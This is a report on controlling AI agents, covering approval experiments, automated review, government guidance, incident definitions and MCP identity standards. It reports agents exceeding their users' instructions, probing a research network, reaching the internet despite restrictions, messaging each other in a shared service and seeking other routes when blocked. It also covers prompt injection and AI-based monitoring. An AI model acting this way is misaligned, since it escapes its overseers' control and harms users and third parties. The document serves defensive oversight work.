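Two experiments tested the quality of people's decisions more directly. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to approve or refuse an agent's requests, half of which broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user wants an auditor to receive only summary totals. The agent asks to send the auditor a file, and only the earlier steps show that it contains the raw invoices. One group of volunteers saw a short description of each request, a second saw its exact details, and a third also saw the original instructions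 and a log of earlier steps. A fourth saw the same information as the third, plus a sentence stating what the action would do.

Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an assistant through a simulated day in a session of about 11 minutes. Seven of the assistant's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass. One group approved or refused every action. A second saw only the ten actions a model had picked out for review, and a third set its own rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data.

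| Study | What people reviewed | Share of requests that were dangerous or unauthorised | Share of those that people refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Permission prompts during a coding exercise | One request per session | 13.6% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Short description | 50% | 45.0% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Exact details of the request | 50% | 56.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues | Instructions and log of earlier steps | 50% | 67.5% |
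| Hossain and colleagues | The same, with the consequence stated | 50% | 75.8% |
| Yan | All 18 actions | 39% | 59.6% |
| Yan | Ten actions picked out by a model | 70% | 53.9% |
| Yan | Actions that people's own rules sent back to them | 52% | 33.2% |

Giving people more facts helped a good deal in Hossain and colleagues' study and accounted for most of the improvement. About half of that gain came from the exact details of the request and half from the instructions and earlier steps. The further gain from stating the consequence could be due to chance. With the consequence stated, the typical decision took 33 seconds, compared with 16 for the short description, and people refused slightly more legitimate requests. Spending half a minute on each decision is practical for eight approvals but not for a thousand, so the better prompt is workable only if people have fewer approvals to make.

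Yan's results are less encouraging, because people who received fewer requests did not refuse more of the bad ones. Participants who could write their own rules chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, which sent most decisions back to them, and they then approved two-thirds of the unauthorised actions they saw. The study does not establish why. Even among people asked about every action, 35% let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet and 21% let it announce publicly that the user was travelling. A reserved gate would cover both kinds of action.

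Not all of those approvals were mistakes. The prompts described each action in plain language, and someone who agrees to a lounge pass may want one, in which case the approval gives the agent new authority. The sums were also small and imaginary. Dangerous requests were much more common in both experiments than in ordinary work, where a person may approve hundreds of harmless actions before seeing a dangerous one. Testers did worst in Anthropic's test, which was the most realistic of the three in this respect.

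None of the three experiments tested the arrangement that defenders propose, in which a person reviews only a few irreversible actions, with the consequences stated, over weeks of real work. The evidence supports parts of it, since people refuse more bad requests when they have the relevant facts and seem to get worse at refusing them as prompts pile up. But even early in a session, Anthropic's testers refused only about one dangerous command in six. Requiring approval only for irreversible actions will therefore still let some bad ones through, and deployers still need to limit the damage one approval can do.

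The reply also works only for agents that rarely take irreversible actions. An agent that answers customers' emails does something irreversible with nearly every message, so asking for approval each time brings back the original problem. For that agent, a short delay before sending and a limit on the number of messages would reduce the harm without relying on anyone's attention.

### Software as the reviewer

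A separate model can also review the agent's actions. In Claude Code's auto mode, read-only actions and edits inside the user's project go ahead without review, and a classifier checks the rest. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls but not the agent's explanations, so those explanations cannot influence its decision. When it blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, a person decides instead.

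Auto mode blocked 89% of the dangerous commands in Anthropic's experiment. An earlier version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of those misses, it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to. It also wrongly blocked 0.4% of a sample of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic's staff.

Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose the mode themselves, so the two groups may also have differed in their tasks and habits.

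Automated review does less good if it only flags actions for a person to decide on. In Yan's second group, the model flagged all seven unauthorised actions, and people approved 46% of them. The classifier can also be wrong, so a fixed spending cap remains useful as a further safeguard. Anthropic acknowledges that auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already checks every action carefully, and still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

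That recommendation depends on who can turn off the review. In Claude Code, users can turn off approval prompts, though an organisation's administrators can set the default mode for everyone. If the bank or database requires approval instead, the request still reaches a person when the agent's own prompts are off.

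## What government guidance asks of those who deploy agents

In 2026 several governments published advice on which agent actions need checks and where those checks belong. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) issued its framework for agents in January and revised it in May after feedback from more than 60 companies. On 1 May CISA (2026), the US cyber security agency, announced *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which it wrote with the Australian Signals Directorate and four other agencies from the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States). In October NIST, NSA and CISA set out ten practices for handling incidents with highly capable agents.

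The three texts recommend many of the same technical controls but differ on how much deployers should let an agent do.

### Who the guidance is for

IMDA's guidance holds any organisation that deploys agents accountable for what they do, whether it builds or buys them. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, product teams test and monitor them, and security teams look for ways to break them. An organisation that buys an agent should agree security and data protection terms in the contract. If the supplier can't offer features such as a log of tool calls, IMDA suggests limiting the agent's use, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

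The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners address governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry, with separate advice for those who develop, sell and operate agents. The US practices are for a narrower audience of organisations that train or evaluate highly capable agents on long tasks with little supervision. Hale (2026), in *Incident Response Practices for SI Agents*, adds that they are aimed especially at unreleased models and models with reduced safeguards. Most of the summer's test incidents involved such models. NIST, NSA and CISA say the practices may also apply to deployers. A shop whose agent reorders stock is very different from the intended reader, but it could use several of the practices.

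None of the three is binding, unlike the general duties in the EU's AI Act. The NSA encourages organisations that use agents, including those in the defence sector, to adopt the measures in the Five Eyes guidance. The guidance itself uses much firmer language, telling organisations never to give agents broad or unrestricted access and to use them only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks.

Some national agencies have also issued narrower advice. Singapore's Cyber Security Agency has a draft addendum on securing agents, and IMDA refers deployers to it for a method called taint tracing. The method maps every route untrusted data could take through a system, including from an incoming email to a payment tool. The Australian Signals Directorate's August notice about the gym-booking assistant extended government advice to private users, who rarely have a security team to interpret it for them.

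### Assessing the risk

IMDA asks deployers to judge the likelihood of an error separately from its impact. Impact depends on how much error the field tolerates, what sensitive data the agent can reach, the range of actions it can take and whether those actions can be reversed. Likelihood rises with the agent's autonomy and the complexity of its task. The May revision added two factors, the complexity of the whole system and reliance on agents that an outside party supplies or runs.

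Access to external systems increases both the impact and the likelihood of harm in the risk assessment. An agent that sends data to an outside service may leak the data or overload the service, which increases the impact. An agent that reads the open web is more exposed to prompt injection, which increases the likelihood. Removing that access therefore reduces both, while adding an approval step mainly reduces the likelihood of a bad action.

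IMDA gives no weights for combining these factors, so two careful assessors could reach different conclusions about the same agent. Waghmare and Sufi had this difficulty even with reversibility alone. A second rating of their tools matched the original class in only about half the cases.

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners start from what can go wrong and sort the risks into five groups.

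| Risk group | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Privilege | An agent has more access than its task needs | An attacker takes over a minor tool and gains a procurement agent's power to approve payments |
| Design and configuration | Software checks permissions only at start-up, or separates agents poorly | An attacker exploits a support agent's old authorisation, then moves on to the agents that handle billing and refunds |
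| Behaviour | An agent pursues its goal in a way nobody intended, or an attacker manipulates it | An agent told to maximise uptime disables security updates to avoid restarts |
| Structural | Errors spread between connected agents and tools | Agents keep handing one another unclear subtasks until the system runs short of resources |
| Accountability | Nobody can trace what caused an action | Several agents handle a payment that turns out to be wrong, and scattered logs hide where the error began |

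In the procurement example, the deploying organisation made the mistakes of giving the agent broad access to reduce friction and reviewing its permissions only at deployment. Other agents then came to rely on its outputs and trust its actions. A careful assessment at deployment would have caught the broad access but not the trust that developed later. The scenario is invented, so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it shows why assessments need to be repeated.

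IMDA recommends that organisations define in advance which changes trigger a new review, because a small change to one agent can affect others connected to it. The Five Eyes agencies recommend checking an agent's authorisation at every request, through a central service. The two measures complement each other, because the check enforces only the permissions on record, and somebody still has to notice when those permissions have become too wide.

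### Limits in software rather than in prompts

IMDA tells deployers to prefer deterministic limits, in which ordinary software applies a fixed rule and gives the same result every time. The deployer should block a tool or make it read-only instead of instructing the agent not to use it. If an agent must follow steps in a set order, the deployer should build that order into the workflow. IMDA makes an exception for risks that are hard to define in advance, such as harmful content, where a model may work better than a fixed rule. It recommends more monitoring or human review where a limit is less reliable.

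In its advice on OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, IMDA tells deployers to enforce human approval through the system around the agent, then try forbidden actions themselves to check that the restrictions work. This test takes little effort, and a similar one might have revealed the open internet connection in Anthropic's test environments.

Terminal 3, a Hong Kong company whose payroll agent appears in IMDA's framework, applies this principle strictly. Before each month's run, the human resources director issues a signed credential that sets out which employee records the agent may use, the rules for expense claims and the most it may transfer in total. The company sets that limit at base salaries plus a margin. Secure hardware holds the salaries and bank details, and the agent receives only reference codes. The hardware checks each action against the credential, and blocks and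 logs any that the credential doesn't allow.

An attacker who hijacked this agent could not make it reveal bank details it had never received. The ceiling also limits the total the agent can pay, but if the agent overpaid one employee and underpaid another by the same amount, the total would stay under the ceiling and another check would have to catch the error. Terminal 3 sells this kind of infrastructure, and its account describes the design but not how often it has blocked anything.

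For networks, the US agencies NIST, NSA and CISA similarly recommend using a strict allowlist and routing any access an agent needs through a monitored gateway. They also tell organisations to expect that agents will frequently find and exploit misconfigurations and vulnerabilities. Ordinary security planning often treats a misconfiguration as something an attacker might eventually find, but an agent that is stuck on its task may find it within hours.

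A gateway that distinguishes reading from writing could have given the UK AI Security Institute the control over GitHub that it lacked. The agencies also want infrastructure to be single-use and agents to communicate only through intended channels. This would have made it harder for OpenAI's agents to leave messages for one another in a shared service.

The US practices also include telling agents the scope of their task and any rules of engagement. The UK institute's experiment with a "DO NOT ATTACK" section suggests that a clear instruction is worth writing, though it cannot replace the allowlist.

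For agents that create other agents, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that no agent may change its own privileges and that any delegation needs an expiry time and a record of who granted what. These rules are close to the theory of delegation. The agencies also say agents should have no write access to logs. IMDA's rule of thumb is that people should not be able to give an agent more authority than they have themselves.

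### Which actions need approval

IMDA suggests human approval for four groups of actions:

- high-stakes actions, such as editing sensitive data or making final decisions in healthcare
- irreversible actions, for which it gives permanent deletion, sending communications and making payments as examples
- unusual behaviour, such as choosing a delivery route twice as long as the median
- actions the user has picked out, such as purchases above a certain amount.

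The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give system resets, deletion of critical records and network egress (data leaving the organisation's network) as examples of actions that need human approval. In particular, they advise quarantining requests to delete logs or audit records until a human has reviewed them. That would stop the insider in their scenario, who asks a patching agent to clean up the firewall logs. The system's designers or operators, not the agent, should decide when an action needs approval.

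IMDA offers its list as examples, so a deployer whose agent answers customer emails all day could choose a sending delay and a daily limit instead of approving every message.

To keep human reviewers attentive, IMDA recommends short approval requests that make the risk clear, and suggests that reviewers give written reasons before deciding on high-risk actions. It also recommends auditing the reviewers, since a low rate of refusals or very quick responses may mean they are approving automatically. Refusal rates and response times are easy to collect but hard to interpret, because most requests deserve approval. Slipping in an occasional dangerous request, as Anthropic did with its paid testers, gives a clearer result because the organisation knows the correct response.

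Another case in the framework, Tencent's coding agent CodeBuddy, limits how often it asks users for approval. The agent reads files without asking. Approval to edit files lasts for one session, while approval to run a shell command is permanent for that project or command. This demands less of users' attention, but a harmful command may resemble an approved one. CodeBuddy therefore looks for suspicious commands and can ask again even when the user has approved the pattern before. Its protection against rare harmful commands depends on how well that detection works.

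To save human attention, the Five Eyes agencies also propose requiring several agents to agree to an action of moderate stakes, and a human to agree as well when the stakes are high. Experimental support for agents checking one another is weak. The study by Srinivasan and colleagues found that having agents review each other's work did not reliably make a team safer. Agents built on the same model may also make the same mistakes, so a fixed limit would be a better second check than another copy of the same agent.

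IMDA says the software should refuse an action by default if the approval system breaks down or the reviewer is asleep. The Five Eyes agencies likewise want agents to stop and escalate to a human when a situation is uncertain.

### Control incidents and shutdown

NIST, NSA and CISA define an SI control incident as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's explicit or implied policies, controls or security measures. They distinguish this from a cybersecurity incident, in which a system or its information is the target, because in a control incident the AI system is the source of the problem. One event can be both, as when an agent breaks into another company's computers.

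The agencies' examples of control incidents include unauthorised financial transactions and unauthorised communications with outsiders, so an incident need not involve hacking. The definition covers an office agent that pays the wrong firm or writes to a customer without permission. It also covers events that affect only the organisation itself.

The definition excludes prompt injection because the agencies treat the attacker as having instructed the agent. It therefore wouldn't cover the hijacked procurement agent in the Five Eyes guidance, even though the financial loss would be the same. This is a problem if a company uses the definition to decide when to act, because staff usually don't know whether someone planted an instruction when an agent starts making strange payments. A shutdown rule should depend on what the agent is doing, and the cause can be investigated afterward.

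The agencies also define a near-miss as an occurrence that did not become a control incident but posed a foreseeable or imminent risk of one. OpenAI's alert of 27 June, when agents were probing its research network, would have been at least a near-miss. Under the practices, an organisation decides in advance what counts as an incident or near-miss and how to score its severity. It also writes a policy for responding to defined scenarios, sets up infrastructure to enforce those responses automatically, and builds a way to block or terminate agents quickly.

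The guidance also recommends drills, which would show people how quickly they could halt an AI system, something many in ISACA's poll did not know. The Five Eyes agencies add ways to limit the damage without fully shutting an agent down, such as automatically reducing its permissions when it behaves unexpectedly or returning it to an earlier version known to work.

Detection is harder when the monitor is also an AI model. In October, Chris Painter, the president of the evaluation organisation METR, told Congress that leading AI companies had come to rely almost entirely on other AI systems to monitor and restrain their models during tests, Johnson reported. They have little choice, given the volume of data. According to Johnson, the US guidance cautions against relying on AI systems alone and recommends that both humans and AI systems test the controls before use. It also encourages companies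 to bring in independent auditors.

The practices call for the organisation to verify and strengthen containment before agents resume work after an incident. OpenAI's experience shows why verification is needed: its agents reached the public internet a day after it restarted its cyber tests with new restrictions. Trying every known way out before the restart would have been a better check on containment than relying on the list of new restrictions.

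Johnson also reported that the agencies want executives to be more personally involved in pausing and restarting projects, once they know the risks. Since an emergency stop cannot wait for an executive, a company that follows this advice would do well to let on-call staff or the software stop an agent immediately, and leave only the restart, which can usually wait, to an executive.

### The position of victims

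The last three US practices concern people outside the organisation, which should coordinate with affected parties, notify the government and share information publicly. It should also have a channel for outsiders to report incidents.

Parnes (2026), in *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, objects that the guidance leaves victims dangerously exposed. The channel for reports and the coordination with affected parties partly answer this objection. An organisation that followed both practices would tell a victim what its agents had done, and would listen if the victim noticed first. AI companies also run the tests and hold the transcripts, so guidance for them can prevent incidents that victims could not.

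But a reporting channel helps only someone who knows whose agent caused the damage. Hugging Face did not know when it disclosed the intrusion into its systems, and other victims often would not know either, because few agents sign their web requests. The practices are also voluntary, so a victim cannot insist on them. The objection is therefore largely right about the time between an intrusion and its explanation, when victims most need help.

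Giving agents identities shortens that time more than any other measure in the three texts. IMDA wants every agent to have a unique, cryptographically verifiable identity tied to a person, a department or a supervising agent. If agents that use the internet had such identities, the owner of a damaged system could find out whom to contact.

### How well the guidance covers the four kinds of action

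All three texts would restrict an agent's access to tools and systems, but their treatment of payments and outside contact varies considerably.

| Action | IMDA | Australian Signals Directorate and partners | NIST, NSA and CISA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Using tools | Fewest tools the task needs; allowlist of trusted tool servers | Approved tools and versions only; authorisation at each request | Least privilege; network allowlist and monitored gateway |
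| Spending money | Approval before payments, or above a sum the user sets | Approval for high-impact actions in general; payments appear in the scenarios | Unauthorised payments count as control incidents |
| Contacting outsiders | Approval before sending communications | Approval before data leaves the network | Unauthorised contact counts as a control incident |
| Changing systems | Approval before permanent deletion; no write access to sensitive databases unless strictly required | Approval for resets and critical deletions; quarantine for requests to delete logs | Access only to systems the task needs; rapid termination |

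IMDA's guidance is the most specific about payments. It gives the example of requiring approval above a certain amount, but an agent could avoid this by splitting the purchase. It also recommends standard commerce protocols for agents that handle transactions. The US agencies recognise an unauthorised payment as an incident, but none of their ten technical controls deals specifically with payments, so a company could follow all ten without capping its agent's daily spending.

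The guidance treats contact with outsiders similarly. Approval protects the organisation from sending something it regrets, but recipients also have interests, such as knowing that an AI agent wrote the message. One of IMDA's cases covers messages from outsiders to an agent. Stability Solutions, a blockchain company, runs 26 internal agents with wide access to company information. It gave its first agent for outsiders a separate, curated set of data, and employees vet people's messages before the agent reads them. This is a strong defence against prompt injection, but staff must read every message, and the company expects to stop vetting them as the agent improves.

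### Low-risk tasks only, or more autonomy by tier

The Five Eyes agencies advise using agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which appears to rule out much of what IMDA is trying to help organisations do. IMDA accepts that some uses are unsuitable for agents, but leaves each organisation to decide whether the remaining risk is tolerable. The difference is clearest in the case of Dayos, a company that replaced its own system for internal IT requests with an agent.

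Before the agent went live, Dayos sorted the types of ticket into three tiers by scoring each type on how bad an error would be, whether anyone could undo it, and whether a human could realistically review each step.

| Tier | Share of tickets | Typical tickets | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | Password resets, access requests, status enquiries | Propose a solution and carry it out once the user confirms; a reviewer audits a sample biweekly |
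| 2 | 30% | Corrections to links between systems, diagnosis of failed connections | Diagnose the fault and propose a fix, which a qualified engineer must approve |
| 3 | 10% | Releases to live systems, security changes, changes to permissions | Nothing |

Dayos says it retired the old system in 45 days and saves $121,000 a year on licences. Dayos sells the platform the agent runs on, and the case gives no error rates, so the case shows that a company can organise the work this way but not how safe the result is.

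The two approaches overlap more than their headline advice suggests. A deployer following the Five Eyes guidance could probably automate most of tier 1 and would leave tier 3 to people, as Dayos does. The approaches differ mainly on tier 2, the 30% of tickets with moderate severity and only partial reversibility. Even there, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners leave some room for agents. They recommend deploying agents in phases, expanding access and autonomy as experience grows and tightening limits again after failures. They also describe how a human should approve high-impact actions, which would be unnecessary if agents were never involved in them.

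The agencies argue for caution because security practices, evaluation methods and standards are still immature. Until these mature, they say, organisations should put resilience, reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency. The incidents of summer 2026, which came after this advice, support it. The agencies also sensibly suggest considering other ways to deal with repetitive work, including dropping low-value processes altogether, which suppliers of agents have little reason to recommend.

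Tiers suit the way organisations already use agents. A business that finds a blanket rule unworkable may ignore it along with the rest of the advice, whereas tiers show where the business needs to be most careful. But tier 2 depends on human approval, the least reliable of the controls. For every 1,000 tickets, Dayos's engineers have to judge 300 proposed fixes. They see a written diagnosis and are qualified to assess it, which should make them more careful than someone clicking through a coding agent's prompts. A limit on what an approved fix can change would still be useful in case they approve a bad one.

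Both approaches also depend on classifying the work correctly, and tasks that look easy can be misclassified. Dayos treats password resets as fully reversible. But if an impostor requests a reset, the impostor is also the user who confirms the agent's proposal, and a second reset will not undo whatever they read in the meantime. Access requests have the same problem. Independently checking the requester's identity would address it better than sending every reset to an engineer.

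The sorting is another weak point. People at Dayos decided which types of ticket belong in which tier, but the agent judges how urgent and complex each ticket is. A badly worded request to change someone's permissions could look like a routine access request, and the agent would then handle it with more autonomy than Dayos intended. To follow the Five Eyes rule that agents never decide when approval is necessary, the deployer would have to put the limit on the action itself. If the account that handles tier 1 tickets cannot change permissions in a live system, the system will refuse the change even if the agent misreads the ticket.

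By the same reasoning, the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks has a weakness. In the procurement scenario, the attacker entered through a tool that the agencies themselves describe as low-risk, and the damage came from what the connected agent could do. Summarising a mailbox is a low-risk task, but an agent that does it is still risky if it has permission to send and delete messages. Deployers should therefore classify agents by the worst harm their permissions allow.

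The Five Eyes advice is the better starting point for a power company or a hospital, where a single failure can endanger people who had no say in the decision. An ordinary business can reasonably use tiers if software enforces the boundaries between them and the agent gets more autonomy only after performing well on that company's own work. Dayos says it will reconsider automating some tier 3 actions once safeguards have been shown to work in real environments. Its tier 1 audits could provide some of that evidence if the company recorded how many errors they found and how many it reversed.

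## Standards for tool access and agent identity

If a support agent must never change permissions in a live system, that system has to identify the account the agent is using and check what that account may do. For a growing number of agents, both steps go through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in 2024. *The 2026-07-28 Specification*, by the protocol's lead maintainers, reports that developers download MCP's main software kits almost half a billion times a month (Soria Parra and Delimarsky, 2026).

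### Following one request

Suppose an agent is writing a monthly report and needs a file from a company's document store. The store sits behind a tool server, a program that offers its functions to agents through MCP. Part of the agent's runtime, called the client, sends the requests. The current rules for access are in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026). They build on OAuth 2.1, a draft standard that lets one program use another on a person's behalf without learning that person's password. The request goes through five steps:

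1. The client asks for the file without any credentials. The tool server refuses, and its reply names the scope the client needs, such as "files:read". A scope is a label for a type of access.
2. The tool server's reply also leads the client to the authorisation server, the system that issues tokens. The tool's owner may run it, or it may be a separate service.
3. The client identifies itself and opens a browser window, where the user approves the access.
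4. The authorisation server returns a one-time code, which the client exchanges for an access token. The client also has to present a secret it created beforehand, so a thief who intercepts the code cannot use it.
5. The client sends the token with every request. The tool server checks that the token is valid, has not expired, covers the operation and was issued for this particular server.

The last of these checks stops a malicious tool server from collecting tokens and using them elsewhere. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) also forbids a tool server from passing the client's token to another service. If the document store needs data from a payroll system, it has to get a separate token for that system. If that token carries the store's own authority rather than the user's, the store could fetch records the user isn't allowed to see. The store would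 then be a confused deputy like Hardy's compiler, and its developer would have to add a check on the user's rights.

The agent's token only lets it read files, so when it tries to save the finished report, the tool server refuses again and lists the missing permission, "files:write", in its response. The client can ask the user for a token that includes this permission and retry, but after a few attempts it has to treat the refusal as permanent. This rule is useful because agents in the summer's incidents often overstepped when something blocked them. But it applies only to the client, and an agent that also has a command line may look for another way to save the file.

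### What the protocol leaves to implementers

Authorisation is optional in MCP. SC Media's *Model Context Protocol overhaul introduces new security challenges for developers* (2026) reported that the July version mandates OAuth 2.1, but a developer can still publish a tool server that requires no token. A tool server that runs as a local program on the user's computer generally gets its credentials from its environment. The specification recommends short-lived tokens but does not require them.

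The tool's developer also decides what each scope covers. "files:write" could cover one folder or all the user's files, and it might include deletion. If the tool server does not name a scope in its first refusal, the client requests every scope on the server's published list. Under the specification, that list is meant to hold only the minimum scopes for basic use, but a careless developer can include every scope.

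Scopes also tend to accumulate. When the client requests a wider token, it includes its earlier scopes along with the new one, so an agent that needed write access to save one report can keep writing files afterwards. The procedure has no step that narrows the token after the agent finishes writing. A deployer who wants least privilege therefore needs tokens that expire quickly, or a separate token for each task.

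A careful developer can do better, because the specification lets a tool server set the required scope based on the details of each request. For example, the server could require one scope to delete a draft and another to delete a whole folder. This comes close to the parameter limits that access-control theory recommends, but each developer has to build it.

WorkOS, a company that sells login services, points out that MCP's specification also omits RFC 9470, an existing internet standard that lets a service demand a fresh login before a sensitive action. Requesting a token with wider access establishes whether the client has permission, but not whether the person at the keyboard is still the account holder.

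In the July version, each request also carries the tool's name in its header, which a gateway can read without opening the message. This makes it easier for a company to block a tool centrally. But SC Media, citing the internet security company Akamai, warned that a request can get past such controls if its header and message don't match. For example, the header might name a search tool while the message calls one that deletes files. Whoever runs the tool server now has to make sure it rejects any request in which the two differ.

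MCP has tightened its authentication rules four times, and older servers may not have kept up (Dhamsania, 2026). A supplier's claim that its product supports MCP is therefore poor evidence of how well the product controls access. A customer should ask which version of MCP the product follows, whether it requires a token, and what each scope permits.

### Why ordinary logins fit agents badly

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) procedure for granting access works best when a person is present to approve it in a browser. In *The New MCP Roadmap* (2026), Soria Parra and Delimarsky write that more and more callers are cloud agents, which may act for an absent user or through sub-agents that should have narrower authority. Existing tool servers often handle these cases with pasted keys and long-lived tokens, according to the protocol's roadmap.

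The problem predates MCP. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) explains that companies built their identity systems for long-lived human accounts, whereas an agent may exist briefly and act for many users. This causes three problems.

Fixed scopes suit people because people leave most of their permissions unused. An accountant who can open every client's file normally opens only the ones the work requires. NIST's *Back to the Future*, an August 2026 post by Bill Fisher and Ryan Galluzzo, warns that an agent may try many routes to its goal, including tools and data nobody expected it to use. Scopes fixed in advance therefore tend to grant too much access or force repeated interruptions.

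An ordinary account belongs to one person. Many people give an agent their own login, so if Alice's agent deletes a database, the records show that Alice did it. An agent shared by several people needs an account with enough access for all of them. This makes it a potential confused deputy, meaning that someone could get it to do things they aren't allowed to do themselves.

Sub-agents are the third difficulty. An agent that holds an ordinary token can pass it to a sub-agent, which then has all of the agent's access. Giving the sub-agent less access requires a narrower token, and MCP's usual procedure for issuing one requires a person at a browser. A sub-agent may also finish in thirty seconds while its key stays valid for a year. Fisher and Galluzzo note that companies often deploy short-lived agents without equally short-lived credentials.

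Asking a person each time is not a good solution, because people stop reading the requests. The same post also describes a danger in elicitation, an MCP feature that lets a tool ask the user for more information during a task. A tool could use it to ask for a password. MCP warns developers against using it to request sensitive information, but users still have to recognise a request that breaks this rule.

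### Standards that could fill the gaps

Engineers have standards for several of these problems, at different stages of completion.

| Problem | Standard | How it helps | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agents in the cloud rely on pasted keys | SPIFFE | The computing platform gives each program a short-lived identity | In use |
| A thief can use a stolen token | DPoP | The client proves with each request that it holds a secret key | Published; MCP is still finalising its support |
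| Scopes are too broad | Rich Authorization Requests | The client describes the access in detail, such as one folder until Friday | Published |
| A user has to approve every tool separately | Identity Assertion grant | The employer's login system can vouch for the user to other services | Draft |
| Authority gets lost when agents delegate | Transaction Tokens | A record of who authorised what travels along the chain | Draft |

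*AI Identity* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that the payments company Block runs a combination of SPIFFE, OAuth and a newer standard called WIMSE in production. This is good evidence that a large company can use existing tools to give its agents identities, but weaker evidence that those tools would work for agents that operate across companies, where no single company controls every login system.

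The OpenID Foundation maintains widely used login standards. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, Nagabhushanaradhya and colleagues, 2025), written for the foundation, analyses those harder cases: agents that keep running after their user has gone, agents that create other agents, and agents that serve several users at once. It also covers how people can consent to actions that happen too quickly to review. MCP's maintainers made much the same cases a priority ten months later. In March 2026 a group at the foundation told NIST that agents need finer-grained access control than organisations have in place (OpenID Foundation, *Response to NIST Request for Information*, 2026).

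Much of the protocol work happens at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Its proposals begin as Internet-Drafts, which can change or expire. One draft, the Identity Assertion grant, reached its fourth version in May 2026, according to *AI AgentTrust & Governance* (2026). Another, IETF's *Agent Identity Architecture* (2026), describes how to tie every agent to a responsible human so that others can check whether the agent is acting within its authority. It sets out a model but leaves the message formats to others, so two companies that adopted it might still be unable to read each other's credentials.

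A third draft, known as AIMS, covers delegated authority. NHIMG, a group that specialises in machine and software identities, explains in *AIMS and agent identity* that the system must record who delegated the authority, what the agent may do with it and when it ends. This is harder than storing a password because the right limits can change with the task. NHIMG also wants a registry that names an owner for every agent's identity, so that someone is responsible for cancelling it when the project ends.

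### Identifying agents to websites

On websites, agents can use the same pages as human visitors. Fisher and Galluzzo note that a business may struggle to tell the two apart, especially when a customer has given an agent their login. The IETF's Web Bot Auth working group has been drafting a solution based on signatures. The company that operates an agent publishes a public key at a known address, the agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website checks the signature. The site can then let one operator's agents read but not post, and it can contact the operator after an incident.

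Identification can also expose the person behind the agent. Today, someone can read about a medical condition without logging in. If that person's agent had to present a lasting identity tied to them, websites could record each visit and share those records with each other. The proposal to tie every agent to a responsible human makes this a realistic risk. Websites might also turn away any agent without a signature from a large company, which would shut out people who run OpenClaw on their own computers.

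To protect users' privacy, the signature could identify only the operator, who can keep the user's name private unless something goes wrong. This works fairly well for customers of a large provider, because websites receive the same signature for all of them. However, the provider then holds a detailed record of what its customers read. When someone runs their own agent, they are both operator and user, so the signature identifies them.

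Anonymous credentials offer more privacy because they let a visitor prove a fact, such as having an account with a recognised provider, without revealing which account. A website can still limit how often each credential is used. But if nobody can trace the credential, it does not help a victim find out who was responsible.

The conflict is much smaller if the identification requirement depends on what the agent does. Reading a public page could need no identification, while posting code or opening an account could require an operator's signature. In the UK AI Security Institute's incident, the serious harm would have come from submitted code and fake accounts rather than from reading. Criminals can leave their agents unsigned under any of these schemes, so websites would still need other defences.

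### NIST's programme

NIST has the broadest government programme on standards for agents, though most of it is unfinished. It launched its AI Agent Standards Initiative on 17 February 2026. NIST's *Announcing the "AI Agent Standards Initiative" for Interoperable and Secure Innovation* describes three pillars: supporting industry-led standards and US leadership in international standards bodies, supporting open-source protocols, and researching agents' security and identity.

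The month before, NIST had issued a request for information on securing agents. The request covered threats, human oversight, secure development and incident response, according to the law firm Pillsbury (2026). On 5 February, NIST followed it with a separate concept paper on identity, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and Artificial Intelligence Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). The paper consists largely of questions, such as whether an agent's identity should last beyond its task and how to revoke its keys. It drew more than 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026).

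| Work | Date in 2026 | Status in early December |
|---|---|---|
| Request for information on agent security | January | Closed in March |
| Concept paper on agent identity | 5 February | Draft; NIST has published a summary of comments |
| AI Agent Standards Initiative | 17 February | Programme under way; its launch announcement promised guidelines |
| Posts on agent identity | 27 August and 27 October | Published as advice |
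| Demonstration of identity standards for agents | No date | Under consideration |
| Taxonomy of attacks on agents and defences | 9 November | Draft; comments close on 18 December |

The August post is the most practical of these for a deployer. In it, Fisher and Galluzzo recommend giving every agent its own identity, linked to the person or system that operates it, and using short-lived tokens with narrow scopes. They argue that the standards for this already exist. The October post, *Design Tenets for Agent Identity Management Systems* (Booth, 2026), is the second in the series and covers design principles.

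NIST is still collecting views on whether a demonstration would be the best way to help, according to its project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*.

In August 2025 NIST also proposed control overlays for AI, including one for single agents and one for groups of agents. The overlays would adapt NIST's existing catalogue of security controls to particular uses. They would be easier to enforce than the posts, because auditors already assess US federal systems against that catalogue.

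The attack taxonomy is more modest and aims to give later standards a common vocabulary (NIST (2026)). None of this work is binding, but Pillsbury expects it to matter because NIST's frameworks often influence regulators' expectations and large customers' contracts. MCP's maintainers have published a new specification and roadmap since the concept paper appeared, so NIST may be endorsing or correcting practices developers have already adopted.

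### OWASP's list of risks

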